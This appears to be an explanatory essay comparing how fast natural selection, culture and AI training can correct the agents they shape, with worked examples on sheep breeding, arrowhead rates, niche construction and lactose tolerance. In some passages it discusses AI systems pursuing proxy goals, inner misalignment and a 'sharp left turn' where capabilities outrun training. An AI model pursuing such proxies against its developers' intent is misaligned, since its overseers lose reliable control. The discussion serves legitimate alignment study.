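# When what is selected changes faster than the process that selects it: culture, genes and AI training

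## Selection, learning and the time a correction takes

Natural selection produced human beings through a slow accumulation of small genetic changes. Humans then produced farming, cities, refined sugar and the contraceptive pill, mostly too quickly for their genes to change much in response. Animal breeders also shape animals by selecting among them, and companies shape artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training them. In each case, a process shapes an agent according to the results it produces, and the agent then acts in the world before the process can respond. The general question is what happens when agents change faster than the process that made them can correct them.

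Some writers on AI risk infer from the human case that an AI could change faster than its training can correct it. One of them, Nate Soares, coined the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities would extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour would not. Critics reply that gradient descent, the usual training method, has no comparable delay. Both positions depend on how selection, learning and training work, and on how long each takes.

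### How selection works, and how fast

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, differences that offspring inherit, and an environment in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants then become more common from one generation to the next, without anyone choosing them. Chance also changes how common gene variants are, mostly those that make little difference to reproduction. A variant spreads by selection because it helped the ancestors of its present carriers reproduce, and it will keep spreading even if a drought ten generations from now will make it fatal.

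Darwin came to the idea of selection largely through the work of breeders, who he thought had often worked without a plan. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, recounts Darwin's favourite case, the fantail pigeon. Darwin thought the first person to favour a bird with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would look like. Keepers bred from the birds they liked best, and a very long series of such choices produced the fantail.

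Geneticists summarise the pace of selection in the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential: the average of some trait among the animals that become parents, minus the average in the whole population. R is the response: the average among the offspring, minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from gene variants whose effects simply add up, and it lies between 0 and 1. (The 2 belongs to the symbol. There is nothing to square.)

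Suppose a flock of sheep yields an average of 4 kg of wool a head and the farmer breeds only from animals averaging 5 kg. Then S is 1 kg. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 kg, and the next generation will average 4.3 kg. The lambs do not inherit the other 0.7 kg of their parents' advantage because it came from good pasture, luck and combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. At this rate a gain of 1 kg takes four generations, or about twelve years if a generation lasts three. The same equation applies in the wild, where S is usually smaller. If heavy fleeces help sheep through the winter only slightly, so that S is 0.05 kg, R is 0.015 kg a generation and the same gain takes about two hundred years.

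The equation is an approximation, and Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that it relies heavily on the parents' genetic values following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers also use the equation to estimate h². In the experiment reported in *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, they selected thale cress for ten generations, measured R and S in each, and used the ratio R/S as their estimate.

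If genes explain none of the differences in a behaviour, h² is zero and so is R, however large S is. For example, some ewes might learn to nudge open a gate and eat a poisonous plant on the other side. If they differ from the rest of the flock only in having stood nearer the gate, their deaths will not make the next generation any less likely to learn the same behaviour.

### Learning within a lifetime

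The ewe took an afternoon to learn. Edward Thorndike, one of the first psychologists to study such learning by experiment, shut cats in small puzzle boxes that opened when the cat pressed a bar or slid a latch, and rewarded each escape with a piece of fish. Their escape times fell gradually, so Thorndike concluded that the cats had no sudden insight and that success had strengthened whatever response came before it. He called this principle the law of effect. Wasserman, following the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, treats this as a second kind of selection, in which the variants are actions and the whole cycle happens within a single life.

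A planner can go faster still by discarding bad options without trying them, as a chess player does with dozens of moves. Wasserman doubts that planning deserves as much credit as people give it. He cites measurements of 470 violins whose sound holes changed from plain circles to the familiar f-shape over several centuries, in steps so small that he thinks trial and error is the likelier explanation. He may well be right about violins, but even a maker who works entirely by trial and error can try a new shape on the next instrument without waiting for a new generation of makers, so learning is still faster than genetic change.

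The usual vocabulary for this two-level arrangement comes from AI research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished a "base optimizer", which searches for a good system, from a "mesa-optimizer", a system found by that search that itself runs a search, for instance through possible plans. They also separated an outer alignment problem from an inner one, and the plainer terms "outer optimizer" and "inner agent" follow that usage. An outer optimizer is a process that shapes agents by keeping or adjusting them according to a criterion. An inner agent is the learner or planner that results. "Inner agent" is a little broader than "mesa-optimizer", since it includes Thorndike's cats whether or not they search through anything in their heads.

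Why would an outer optimizer produce agents that can outpace it? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Let P be the total effort of the outer optimizer, N the number of different situations the agent will meet, and x the amount of optimizing the agent does for itself in each. Building an agent with that ability costs f(x), and what remains of P must cover all N situations. The effort that bears on any one situation is then

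(P − f(x))/N + x

If each unit of x takes 50 units to build, then with 10 situations, one more unit of x takes away 5 units of ready-made preparation per situation and gives back 1. With 500 situations, it takes away only 0.1 and still gives back 1, so a learner is worth building in a varied world. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it suggests that the gap in speed is no accident. An inner agent is useful because it can respond to a new situation at once, while the outer optimizer can only revise the agent afterwards.

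The agent need not care about the outer optimizer's criterion. For natural selection, that criterion is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, an individual's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Selection acts on the results of behaviour, so any feeling that reliably led to surviving children could spread, as hunger and sexual desire did. Such feelings are proxies: things an agent seeks or avoids because they once went along with what the outer optimizer selected for. A wish to spread one's genes would have worked poorly in their place. Early humans could not have discovered that genes existed, and Hubinger and colleagues remark that a child with only that wish would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the child an immediate reason to avoid stubbing its toe. But a proxy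 continues to motivate behaviour after its connection with reproduction has weakened, as when people who enjoy sex decide not to have children.

### How training shapes a model

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described an early learning machine that played a board game. It judged positions by adding up factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, each multiplied by a number for its importance. From time to time it stopped playing, went through the record of past games to work out which numbers would have fitted the won games best, and then resumed play with those numbers. Wiener reported that machines of this kind could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours.

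The numbers in a modern neural network, called weights, do a similar job. A network takes in numbers that represent, say, text or an image, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and passes them through many similar rounds to produce an output. A large model has billions of weights, and no one writes them by hand. Training starts with more or less random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce a measured error.

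A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show a step. Its output is w times its input. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w, here −16, which means that raising w will lower the error. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small fraction of it:

new w = old w − (step size × slope)

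With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the error is zero. Real training adjusts all the weights together, using one batch of examples after another. For a language model, the error usually measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text. Each step lowers the error only on the current examples, so gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, although the developers who choose the examples usually do plan ahead.

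Many tasks have no single right answer to compare the model's output with. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles learning in Thorndike's boxes, and proxies can arise here too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things. Both policies score the same until it enters a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door.

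Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. The model can still change its behaviour in response to the text it is reading, which researchers call in-context learning, but its successes and failures no longer alter its weights. Correcting the weights has to wait until somebody trains the model again.

| Setting | Outer optimizer | Inner agent | What a correction alters |
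|---|---|---|---|
| Wild populations | Natural selection | An animal or a person | Gene frequencies, over generations |
| Animal breeding | A breeder choosing parents | A domestic animal | Gene frequencies, over generations |
| AI training | Gradient descent | The model in training | Weights, at every step |
| AI in use | Gradient descent, once developers restart it | The released model | Weights, when developers retrain and replace the model |

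The comparison across the rows has limits. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive close scrutiny. One large difference they mention is that gradient descent sets the weights directly, whereas natural selection changes DNA, which builds a brain only through a long, indirect process.

### Correction lag

A correction has four steps: a fault appears, somebody or something detects it, the agents change, and the changed agents replace the old ones. Correction lag is the time from the appearance of an unwanted behaviour to its removal from the agents in use. It is the sum of the three intervals between these steps, so a long delay in any one of them makes the lag long.

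Wiener illustrated more than one of these delays. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, set to maximum output, may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Stopping the machines would have been easy, and the whole delay is in detecting the problem. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy can see that the enchanted broom is flooding the house, but he doesn't know the spell to stop it. Wiener observes that he might have drowned while looking it up in his master's library.

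In natural selection nobody detects a harmful tendency, and calling it "unwanted" can only mean that its carriers leave fewer offspring. Correction depends on gene variants that already exist or that mutation has yet to supply, and replacement then proceeds at the rate given by R = h²S. A breeder may notice a fault within a season but still has to wait for the animals to breed. In training, a bad output can affect the weights at the next step, provided that the measured error reflects it. For the agent in the maze, there is no error to measure as long as every door is red, so the fault goes undetected through any number of steps.

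Whether a lag is harmless or serious depends on how quickly the agents change. A six-month lag is short if they take up a new habit once in ten years, but if they take one up every week, about 26 more will have appeared before the first is gone. A speed mismatch occurs when inner agents change their behaviour or their surroundings faster than the outer optimizer can respond.

How fast a correction works is separate from what it aims at, though discussions of the human case often confuse the two. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". But a fast corrector can also have the wrong aim. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. It might win on points at the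 cost of national survival, and faster training under the same rules would only make it better at doing so. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the criterion and what the designers intend the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the criterion and what the agent pursues the inner alignment problem. Faster correction can help with only the inner one.

By the criterion of natural selection, a couple who could have children but choose not to are a fault to be corrected, though they would not describe themselves that way. If natural selection could remove such choices from the population within a year, the speed mismatch would disappear, but hardly anyone would think people were better off. Developers who train an AI are in a different position, because they choose the criterion and have to live with what the agent does until a correction takes effect.

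## The settlement of the planet: how much faster culture changes than genes

People live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, yet all eight billion of them are less genetically varied than some single populations of chimpanzees. Other mammals that spread across such varied environments usually split into species with different bodies. Humans mostly adapted by changing their clothing, shelter and ways of hunting, and taught the changes to each other. Several researchers have tried to measure how much faster cultural change is than genetic evolution, and their estimates range from no faster to about 300 times faster.

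### Why culture can change quickly

A gene passes only from parent to child. A way of sewing a waterproof seam can also pass from an aunt to her niece, between neighbours, or from a girl to her little brother, and any of them can switch to a better one the next winter. The anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compares this sideways spread to an epidemic. He adds that mutations arise at random, whereas people alter a tool on purpose and hand on the altered version. Their foresight may be poor, as with the violin makers, but even a poor guess about what will keep out the cold is better than a random change.

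Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, an economist and an ecologist at the University of Maine, fit culture into the breeder's equation. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the response to selection by the generation time, G, to get a rate:

change per year = h²S / G

For genes, G is the average age of parents when their children are born. For culture, it is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which may be a few seconds. Suppose h²S is 1 cm for both arm length and arrow length. If a human generation lasts 20 years, average arm length will increase by 0.05 cm a year. If archers teach others two years after they learn, average arrow length will increase by 0.5 cm a year, ten times as fast.

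The other two terms may also favour culture. Teachers correct their pupils' mistakes, which makes copies more faithful and raises h². Learners often choose the most successful person to imitate, which raises S, although Waring and Wood concede that learning from many people at once tends to lower it. The equation covers only selection among existing variants, so any change from deliberate invention is additional.

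None of this means that culture must change quickly. Perreault points to the small stone blades that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used for more than 3,000 years, and to Japanese swordsmiths, who have followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700. People tend to conform, and groups often punish members who break with custom. Biological evolution, by contrast, can be fast enough that Darwin's finches change measurably from one year to the next.

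### When culture became cumulative

Many animals learn from each other, and researchers count the resulting local habits as culture. Cumulative culture, which is rarer, is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Without this build-up, people would have gained little useful knowledge from copying their neighbours, even over a million years.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (2024), Paige and Perreault counted the steps in 62 stone tool-making sequences from 57 sites to find out when cumulative culture began. To learn how complicated a tool can get without inherited know-how, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, in the efforts of inexperienced human stone-workers, and in experiments where stones were struck at random. These took between one and six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU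 study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

Until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers stayed within that range. Over the next 1.2 million years they reached seven steps, just above it. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that by around 600,000 years ago some sequences had as many as 18 steps, and Paige and Perreault conclude that nobody could have worked those out alone.

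Evidence about teaching points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first signs of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Modern volunteers find many of that period's stone tools, and the technique of gluing a stone point to a shaft, difficult or impossible to master by watching alone.

People may have started accumulating knowledge before this date, in making baskets, nets and wooden tools, which rarely survive. Even simple stone tools can come from a long tradition of copying. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps among dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early and simple toolmaking tradition, and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill and had to reinvent it. Toolmakers may have handed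 down the basic technique for a very long time before anyone added much to it.

Either way, cumulative culture is probably older than *Homo sapiens*, which appeared about 300,000 years ago. Human genes and culture had a long time to adjust to each other before culture clearly began to change faster.

### Arrowheads against finches

Perreault's 2012 study was the first systematic comparison of the speeds of cultural and biological change. He collected 573 rates of cultural change from the archaeological literature, for traits such as the length of arrowheads, the depth of pit houses and the bore of clay pipes. He compared them with 503 rates of change in animal bodies, from living and fossil populations, and left out animals in laboratories or in places that people had disturbed.

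To put a pipe and a beak on one scale, he used the darwin, a unit of proportional change:

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. If arrowheads lengthen from 40 mm to 44 mm in 200 years, the logarithms differ by about 0.095, Δt is 0.0002, and the rate is about 477 darwins. The rate is the same for a longhouse that grows by 10 per cent in the same time.

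The simple averages were 4,709 darwins for culture and 3,187 for animals, but they mean little because a rate depends heavily on the time between measurements. Suppose the arrowheads grow to 44 mm, shrink back to 40 and grow to 44 again, all within 1,000 years. Comparing only the first arrowheads with the last gives 95 darwins, a fifth of the earlier figure, because the changes in between cancel out. Biologists knew of this effect in animals, and Perreault found it in technology too. It partly explains why ancient technology seems to have changed so slowly, because older finds tend to be further apart in time.

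He therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared them at equal intervals. The lines meet at about a month, when the typical change is around 1 per cent in both. Over one year, technologies change about 1.5 times as fast as animal bodies (21,989 darwins against 14,707). Over a thousand years, they change 5.7 times as fast (348.5 darwins against 60.9). In that time, a typical technological measurement changes by about 42 per cent and a typical animal one by about 6 per cent.

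The ratio of cultural to animal rates grows with the interval because animal rates fall more steeply. In Perreault's model, cultural rates are inversely proportional to the interval raised to the power 0.60, and animal rates to the interval raised to the power 0.79. The ratio is therefore proportional to the interval raised to the power 0.19, so an interval a thousand times longer makes it nearly four times larger.

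Many of the fast animal rates come from species that live for only months, so Perreault also recalculated the rates as change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years. He had to drop the fossils because their generation times are not well known. Compared with the 283 animal rates that remained, culture again changed faster at every interval.

Perreault's figures probably understate the difference. When the tools at a site change suddenly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their ways or another people moved in, so he used only cases that looked continuous and may have missed the fastest changes. Some of the short-term change in animals may also come from food or climate rather than genes. A more basic limit is that he measured the sizes of objects, and a change in size, such as a thinner pipe stem, need not have helped anyone survive. He himself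 doubts how far his results extend to norms, institutions and political structures.

### Pop songs against moths

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues reached what looked like the opposite conclusion, that on the whole culture and some wild animals change at about the same rate. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they studied 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. They tracked many traits in each over about half a century, such as loud guitars, engine power or the amount of grief in a novel, and compared the rates of change with those of closely watched wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

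Leroi's explanation is that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same". Listeners like a little novelty, but not too much. Guitar rock drops out of the charts and returns a few years later, and most of the change cancels out, as with the arrowheads.

The team had chosen fast-evolving animals for the comparison. Biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, and the team regarded their rates of change as close to the upper limit for organisms. The team also had no data on computers or telephones, and Leroi told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that computers would almost certainly have shown very fast change.

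In the same article, Perreault objected that the animals in the study breed about once a year. He thought the relevant question was how fast a species would evolve if it took as long as humans to reproduce. Leroi replied that if a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, then a song's generation also lasts about a year, so a moth is a fair comparison. He agreed, however, that even the slowest of the cultural objects he studied changed faster than human biology.

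Leroi and Perreault are each right about their own question. Leroi wanted to know whether culture and organisms evolve by similar processes, and moths are a suitable comparison for that. But changes in moths' genes cannot correct what people do. If the concern is whether human behaviour can change faster than the selection that acts on humans, Perreault has the better comparison, because the relevant rate is that of human genetic change.

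### The human range against other mammals

Both studies followed single traits. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) tried to measure a whole achievement, humans' occupation of nearly all the land on Earth.

He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the area each group occupies relates to three signs of how much it has evolved: its age, its number of species and the spread of their body sizes. This let him estimate how old and how varied a typical mammal lineage would be by the time it covered as much ground as people do, about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres). ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* gives the age as roughly 88 million years, against about 300,000 for humans, a ratio of about 290. Scientific American's *Humans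 conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports that the typical lineage would also have split into some 2,200 species. The grey wolf comes closest to humans of any single species, with a range half the size.

Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups. He concluded that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups, so a hunter from the Kalahari might not survive long in Greenland. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* reports that mammal ranges are on average nearly 250 times the size of the areas that groups with their own language occupy. But the paper also offers other explanations for this difference. Mammals of different sizes can share the same ground more easily than human groups can, and languages may split faster than species do.

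The 88 million years are an estimate of the time that usually goes with a large range, not a measurement of how long genetic adaptation to the Arctic or the desert must take. Old lineages may range widely partly because they have had longer to spread, and many mammals stop at a coast even if they could survive on the other side. People used boats, a product of culture, to cross the water, but some of the time this saved was time spent travelling rather than adapting genetically.

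The ratio also depends on when the expansion is taken to have begun. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi, Cerasoni et al., 2025) uses dated archaeological sites to reconstruct the habitats that people occupied in Africa over the past 120,000 years. About 70,000 years ago, people began to use a much wider variety of habitats, from forests to deserts, and the groups that spread out of Africa after 50,000 years ago already had this flexibility. If the expansion began 70,000 years ago, the same 88 million years give a ratio of more than 1,200. If it began with the complex stone tools of 600,000 years ago, the ratio is about 150.

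Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and had no part in the work, thinks culture was probably a key to the human expansion, but says the decisive factor could instead have been cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these. A map of where people live cannot show which factor was decisive. Perreault's method can only show that humans spread much faster than mammals normally do, and culture is then the most plausible reason.

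Range also doesn't measure what people change after they arrive. Printing and antibiotics, for example, hardly altered the area that humans occupy. The settlement of the planet was also very successful by the criterion of natural selection, since people who moved into empty country and raised children there passed on their genes. So a large speed mismatch can last for tens of thousands of years while the agents continue to do what the outer optimizer selects for.

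### Remedies that arrive before selection does

Waring and Wood think culture now does much of what natural selection used to do. They divide the process into stages. At first, genes that make learning easier spread because learning is useful. Then genes and culture reinforce each other, because useful knowledge favours larger brains, which can hold more of it. In the last stage, people solve problems through culture before their genes can respond, which Waring and Wood call preemption. They think humans entered this stage recently and still have a long way to go.

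The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives poor eyesight as one example. Suppose that short-sighted hunters once raised fewer children than others. Selection would then have worked slowly against short sight. Once everyone who needs glasses has them, short-sighted people raise as many children as anyone else, so S falls to zero. By the breeder's equation, the response is then also zero, however heritable short sight may be, and more time would not help selection catch up.

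People also use cultural remedies for problems that culture created. Better dental care lets people keep their teeth longer, which can leave no room for the wisdom teeth, so dentists take them out. Genes keep changing under these conditions, but not in a way that reduces the need for help. Waring and Wood say that women born by caesarean section are more likely to need one themselves, because surgeons now save mothers and babies who would once have died.

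Whether this amounts to a general shift is harder to establish. Waring and Wood propose to track it with two fractions. The first is the share of inherited variation in people's traits that comes from culture:

T_P = η²_C / (η²_C + η²_G)

η²_C is the proportion of the differences between people that culture explains, and η²_G is the proportion that genes explain. If culture accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in some trait and genes for 20 per cent, T_P is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second fraction, T_ω, is the share of the variation in reproductive success that lies between groups and not between members of the same group. If the theory is right, both should rise towards 1 over the long run. The correlation between people's genes and their culture should first rise and then fall, and gene variants that used to be harmful should become more common.

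The first fraction, T_P, measures differences between people, so it can fall just when preemption is complete and a remedy has reached everyone. For example, culture explains much of the variation in how well people see if half of them have glasses, but none of it if they all do. Waring and Wood also admit that separating cultural from genetic influence is difficult, if not impossible, for a trait such as cooperation, and that genes still play an overwhelmingly large part in shaping human traits.

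There is also evidence that culture often sets off genetic change. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* (Fogarty and Otto, 2024) notes that much of the recent selection that biologists have detected in humans, some of it within the last 10,000 years, is linked to cultural practices such as farming and medicine. A fairer test of preemption would therefore take one hazard at a time and compare populations that found a remedy early with those that found it late. If preemption is real, the genetic response should be weaker where the remedy came earlier. Waring and Wood's team plans to build mathematical models and collect data over the long term. It has illustrated its hypothesis well but has not yet measured a trend.

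### Why the ratios run from 1 to 300

| What changed | Compared with | Time span | Culture's speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs, cars, novels and medical articles | Wild animals that breed about once a year | About 50 years | About 1 |
| Sizes of artefacts | Sizes of animals' bodies and body parts | 1 year | 1.5 |
| Sizes of artefacts | Sizes of animals' bodies and body parts | 1,000 years | 5.7 |
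| The area humans occupy | Mammal lineages with an equally large range | 300,000 years | About 290 |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of animal. Suppose a moth with a one-year generation changes as fast as pop music. An animal that changed as much per generation but had 20-year generations would change a twentieth as fast, so the ratio of cultural to biological speed would rise from 1 to 20.

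The ratio also depends on the time span. If Perreault's two fitted lines ran on to 300,000 years, far beyond most of his artefacts, it would reach about 17. That is still well short of 290, but the last row measures a much larger change than a change in an object's size. To occupy every climate, a mammal lineage has to change many traits at once and usually split into separate species, because interbreeding would otherwise blend the local adaptations away. Human groups can live side by side, marry each other and still teach their children different ways of getting food, so they save the time that splitting would have taken.

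These figures are all far below the factor of 100,000 that the AI researcher Quintin Pope has proposed, and none is a constant that applies to other cases. They are also averages over long periods, whereas a correction has to deal with one particular behaviour. If a harmful habit spreads through a country in five years, natural selection has had less than one human generation to respond.

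## Milk and sugar: people remake the environment their bodies were fitted to

Glasses and caesarean sections stop natural selection from acting on a problem, but other inventions give it something new to act on. When farmers began to milk their animals, they added lactose to their diet, a sugar that hardly any adult could digest. Over several thousand years, the genes of many of their descendants changed. Europeans began to eat large amounts of refined sugar only about three centuries ago, so their genes have had little time to change.

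### Organisms that change what selects them

A beaver that dams a stream creates a pond, and its young grow up where swimming well matters more than it did before. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee used the term niche construction for the process by which organisms change their own environment and so change the selection that acts on them. With Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, he developed the idea into a general theory in *Niche Construction* (2003). A dam can also outlast the beavers that built it. Odling-Smee called this ecological inheritance, because the young receive an altered environment as well as their parents' genes.

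*An introduction to niche construction theory* traces the idea to the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin, who objected to the picture of organisms passively adapting to whatever surrounds them. Lewontin put the contrast into two pairs of equations. In the usual picture,

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organisms and E for their environment, and each equation gives a rate of change. The organisms adapt to the environment, which changes for reasons of its own, such as an ice age. In Lewontin's alternative,

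dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the O in the last bracket, which means that the environment now depends partly on what the organisms do. Their activities therefore affect which gene variants selection favours. A population can be badly adapted to conditions that its own members produced, and if they keep changing those conditions, it may never catch up.

Some changes people make to their environment create new selection, and others, such as warm clothing, protect people from it. *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* lists both effects. It notes that niche construction can help organisms endure a hostile environment, and can even let an otherwise harmful variant spread to the whole population.

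One invention can also remove one cause of death and add another. Clothes keep out the cold, but they gave lice a new place to live, and the body lice that live in clothing carry typhus. To predict how genes will respond to a new technology, we need to know which causes of death or childlessness it removed and which it added.

Biologists disagree about whether facts such as beavers building dams call for a new theory, though few doubt the facts themselves. In *Niche Markets*, a review of the 2003 book, Manning and Godfray (2004) quote its claim that niche construction is "a second major participant in evolution" after natural selection, and that it requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory. They considered these claims bold.

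*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* replies that biologists have studied how organisms affect their own selection since Darwin wrote about earthworms and corals. The first mathematical models of selection, by Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, included it too. If peahens prefer long tails, for example, their preference determines which peacocks breed, and standard theory covers this as sexual selection.

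Laland later examined the disagreement with four sceptics in *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014), which describes advocates as putting niche construction on a level with natural selection. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an evolutionary process. Natural selection sorts gene variants, whereas a dam only alters the conditions under which the sorting happens. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument here, but both sides accept that the feedback exists, and what they call it does not affect how fast genes respond.

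### Milk before the means to digest it

Babies make lactase, an enzyme that splits lactose into two smaller sugars that the gut can absorb. In most people, production falls steeply between weaning and adolescence. Any lactose they drink after that passes into the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it, often causing cramps, wind or diarrhoea. About a third of the world's adults keep making lactase, a trait known as lactase persistence. In Europe it comes mainly from a one-letter change in the DNA near the lactase gene. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that the trait is dominant, so one copy of the variant, from either parent, is enough.

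Archaeologists test the fat left in ancient pots to find out when Europeans began to use milk. Fat soaks into unglazed clay and can survive there for thousands of years. The milk fat of cattle, sheep and goats has a different balance of carbon isotopes from their body fat, so a chemist can tell which of the two a pot once held.

Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, assembled 6,899 animal fat residues from 554 sites, from 7000 BC to AD 1500. They found that milk use was widespread from the beginning of farming but rose and fell differently across regions. The first farmers in Britain used a great deal of milk, while the team found almost no evidence of it in Greece. Milk was less common in central Europe, where earlier researchers had placed the origin of lactase persistence, than to the west, north or south-east.

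The same researchers collected DNA results from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. The earliest carrier of the European variant lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably frequent only by about 2000 BC. *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe*, a summary from the University of Bristol, which led the research, gives a later date of around 1000 BC for when the trait became common. Either way, Europeans had used milk for some 5,000 years before many adults could digest it fully.

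*Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* points out that adults without lactase can safely consume modest amounts of milk, and much more if they first turn it into yogurt or cheese. Fermentation uses up some of the lactose, and cheesemakers drain off more of it with the whey. Farmers at Pokrovnik, a site near the Adriatic, were making cheese about 7,200 years ago, according to *Fatty acid specific δ13C values reveal earliest Mediterranean cheese production*, when European farmers lacked the variant. Turning milk into yogurt and cheese was thus a second invention that partly protected people from the effects of the new sugar dairying had exposed them to.

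On the older account, the variant spread because people who could digest milk got more food from it and had more surviving children, and as they came to depend more on milk, selection for the variant grew stronger. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, thought the variant was unlikely to give any advantage without a supply of fresh milk. One version of the older account stresses the vitamin D and calcium in milk, which northern farmers might have lacked because they got too little sunlight.

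Evershed and colleagues tested the older account in two ways. First, they modelled selection for the variant as stronger in places and periods where more pots held milk fat. This model explained the variant's spread no better than one in which selection was equally strong everywhere and always. They had checked with simulated data that their method could detect a link with the amount of milk if one existed.

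They also looked at about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical records. Of those without lactase persistence, 92 per cent mainly drank cow's milk, against 93 per cent of those with it. The two groups differed little or not at all in death rates, number of children, vitamin D or bone density. In China, where most adults lack the trait, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in fifty years. Evidently lactose does little harm to most healthy adults, which makes it hard to see why selection for the trait was so strong.

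Prehistoric farmers were often unhealthy, and the team proposes two ways this could have made lactose intolerance more dangerous. In a famine, people who had run out of other food would drink fresh milk without waiting to ferment it, and diarrhoea that is merely unpleasant for a well-fed adult can kill a starving one. Infections could have had a similar effect even outside famines. As settlements grew and people lived closer to their animals, more of them would already have been losing fluid to disease, and undigested lactose would have made the loss worse. The team suspects that many of the victims were older children, who had stopped making lactase but had not yet had children themselves.

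To test these ideas, the researchers used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate how densely people had lived, as a stand-in for infection, and how sharply their numbers rose and fell, as a stand-in for famine. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection varied with the swings in population than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with the density of settlement.

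These large ratios show only that each model did better than one with constant selection. A fall in the number of radiocarbon dates is not direct evidence of deaths, let alone deaths from drinking milk. The amount of sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than constant selection did, so the vitamin D explanation remains possible, although sunlight varies with latitude and so do some of the migrations that carried the variant. The evidence against the simple nutritional account is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

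If famine and disease were responsible, dairying may have done little harm for long periods, then serious harm when harvests failed or when other cultural changes, such as larger and dirtier villages, made diarrhoea more dangerous. Someone watching the first milk drinkers would have had no reason to expect a genetic response.

### How long a sweep takes

Selection on a single gene variant is easier to time than selection on wool or eyesight. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage a variant gives its carriers each generation. If s is 0.02, carriers have on average 102 children for every 100 that non-carriers have.

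Let p be the variant's frequency, so that its odds are p/(1 − p). Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, which adds about s to their natural logarithm. After n generations,

ln[p/(1 − p)] ≈ ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + sn

where p₀ is the starting frequency. At 0.1 per cent the odds are 1 to 999 and their logarithm is −6.9. At 50 per cent the odds are even and the logarithm is 0. The variant therefore takes about 6.9/s generations to get from one to the other, a rise that geneticists call a sweep. The table works this out for two round values of s and for the published estimates of Evershed and colleagues, counting 28 years to a generation as they do.

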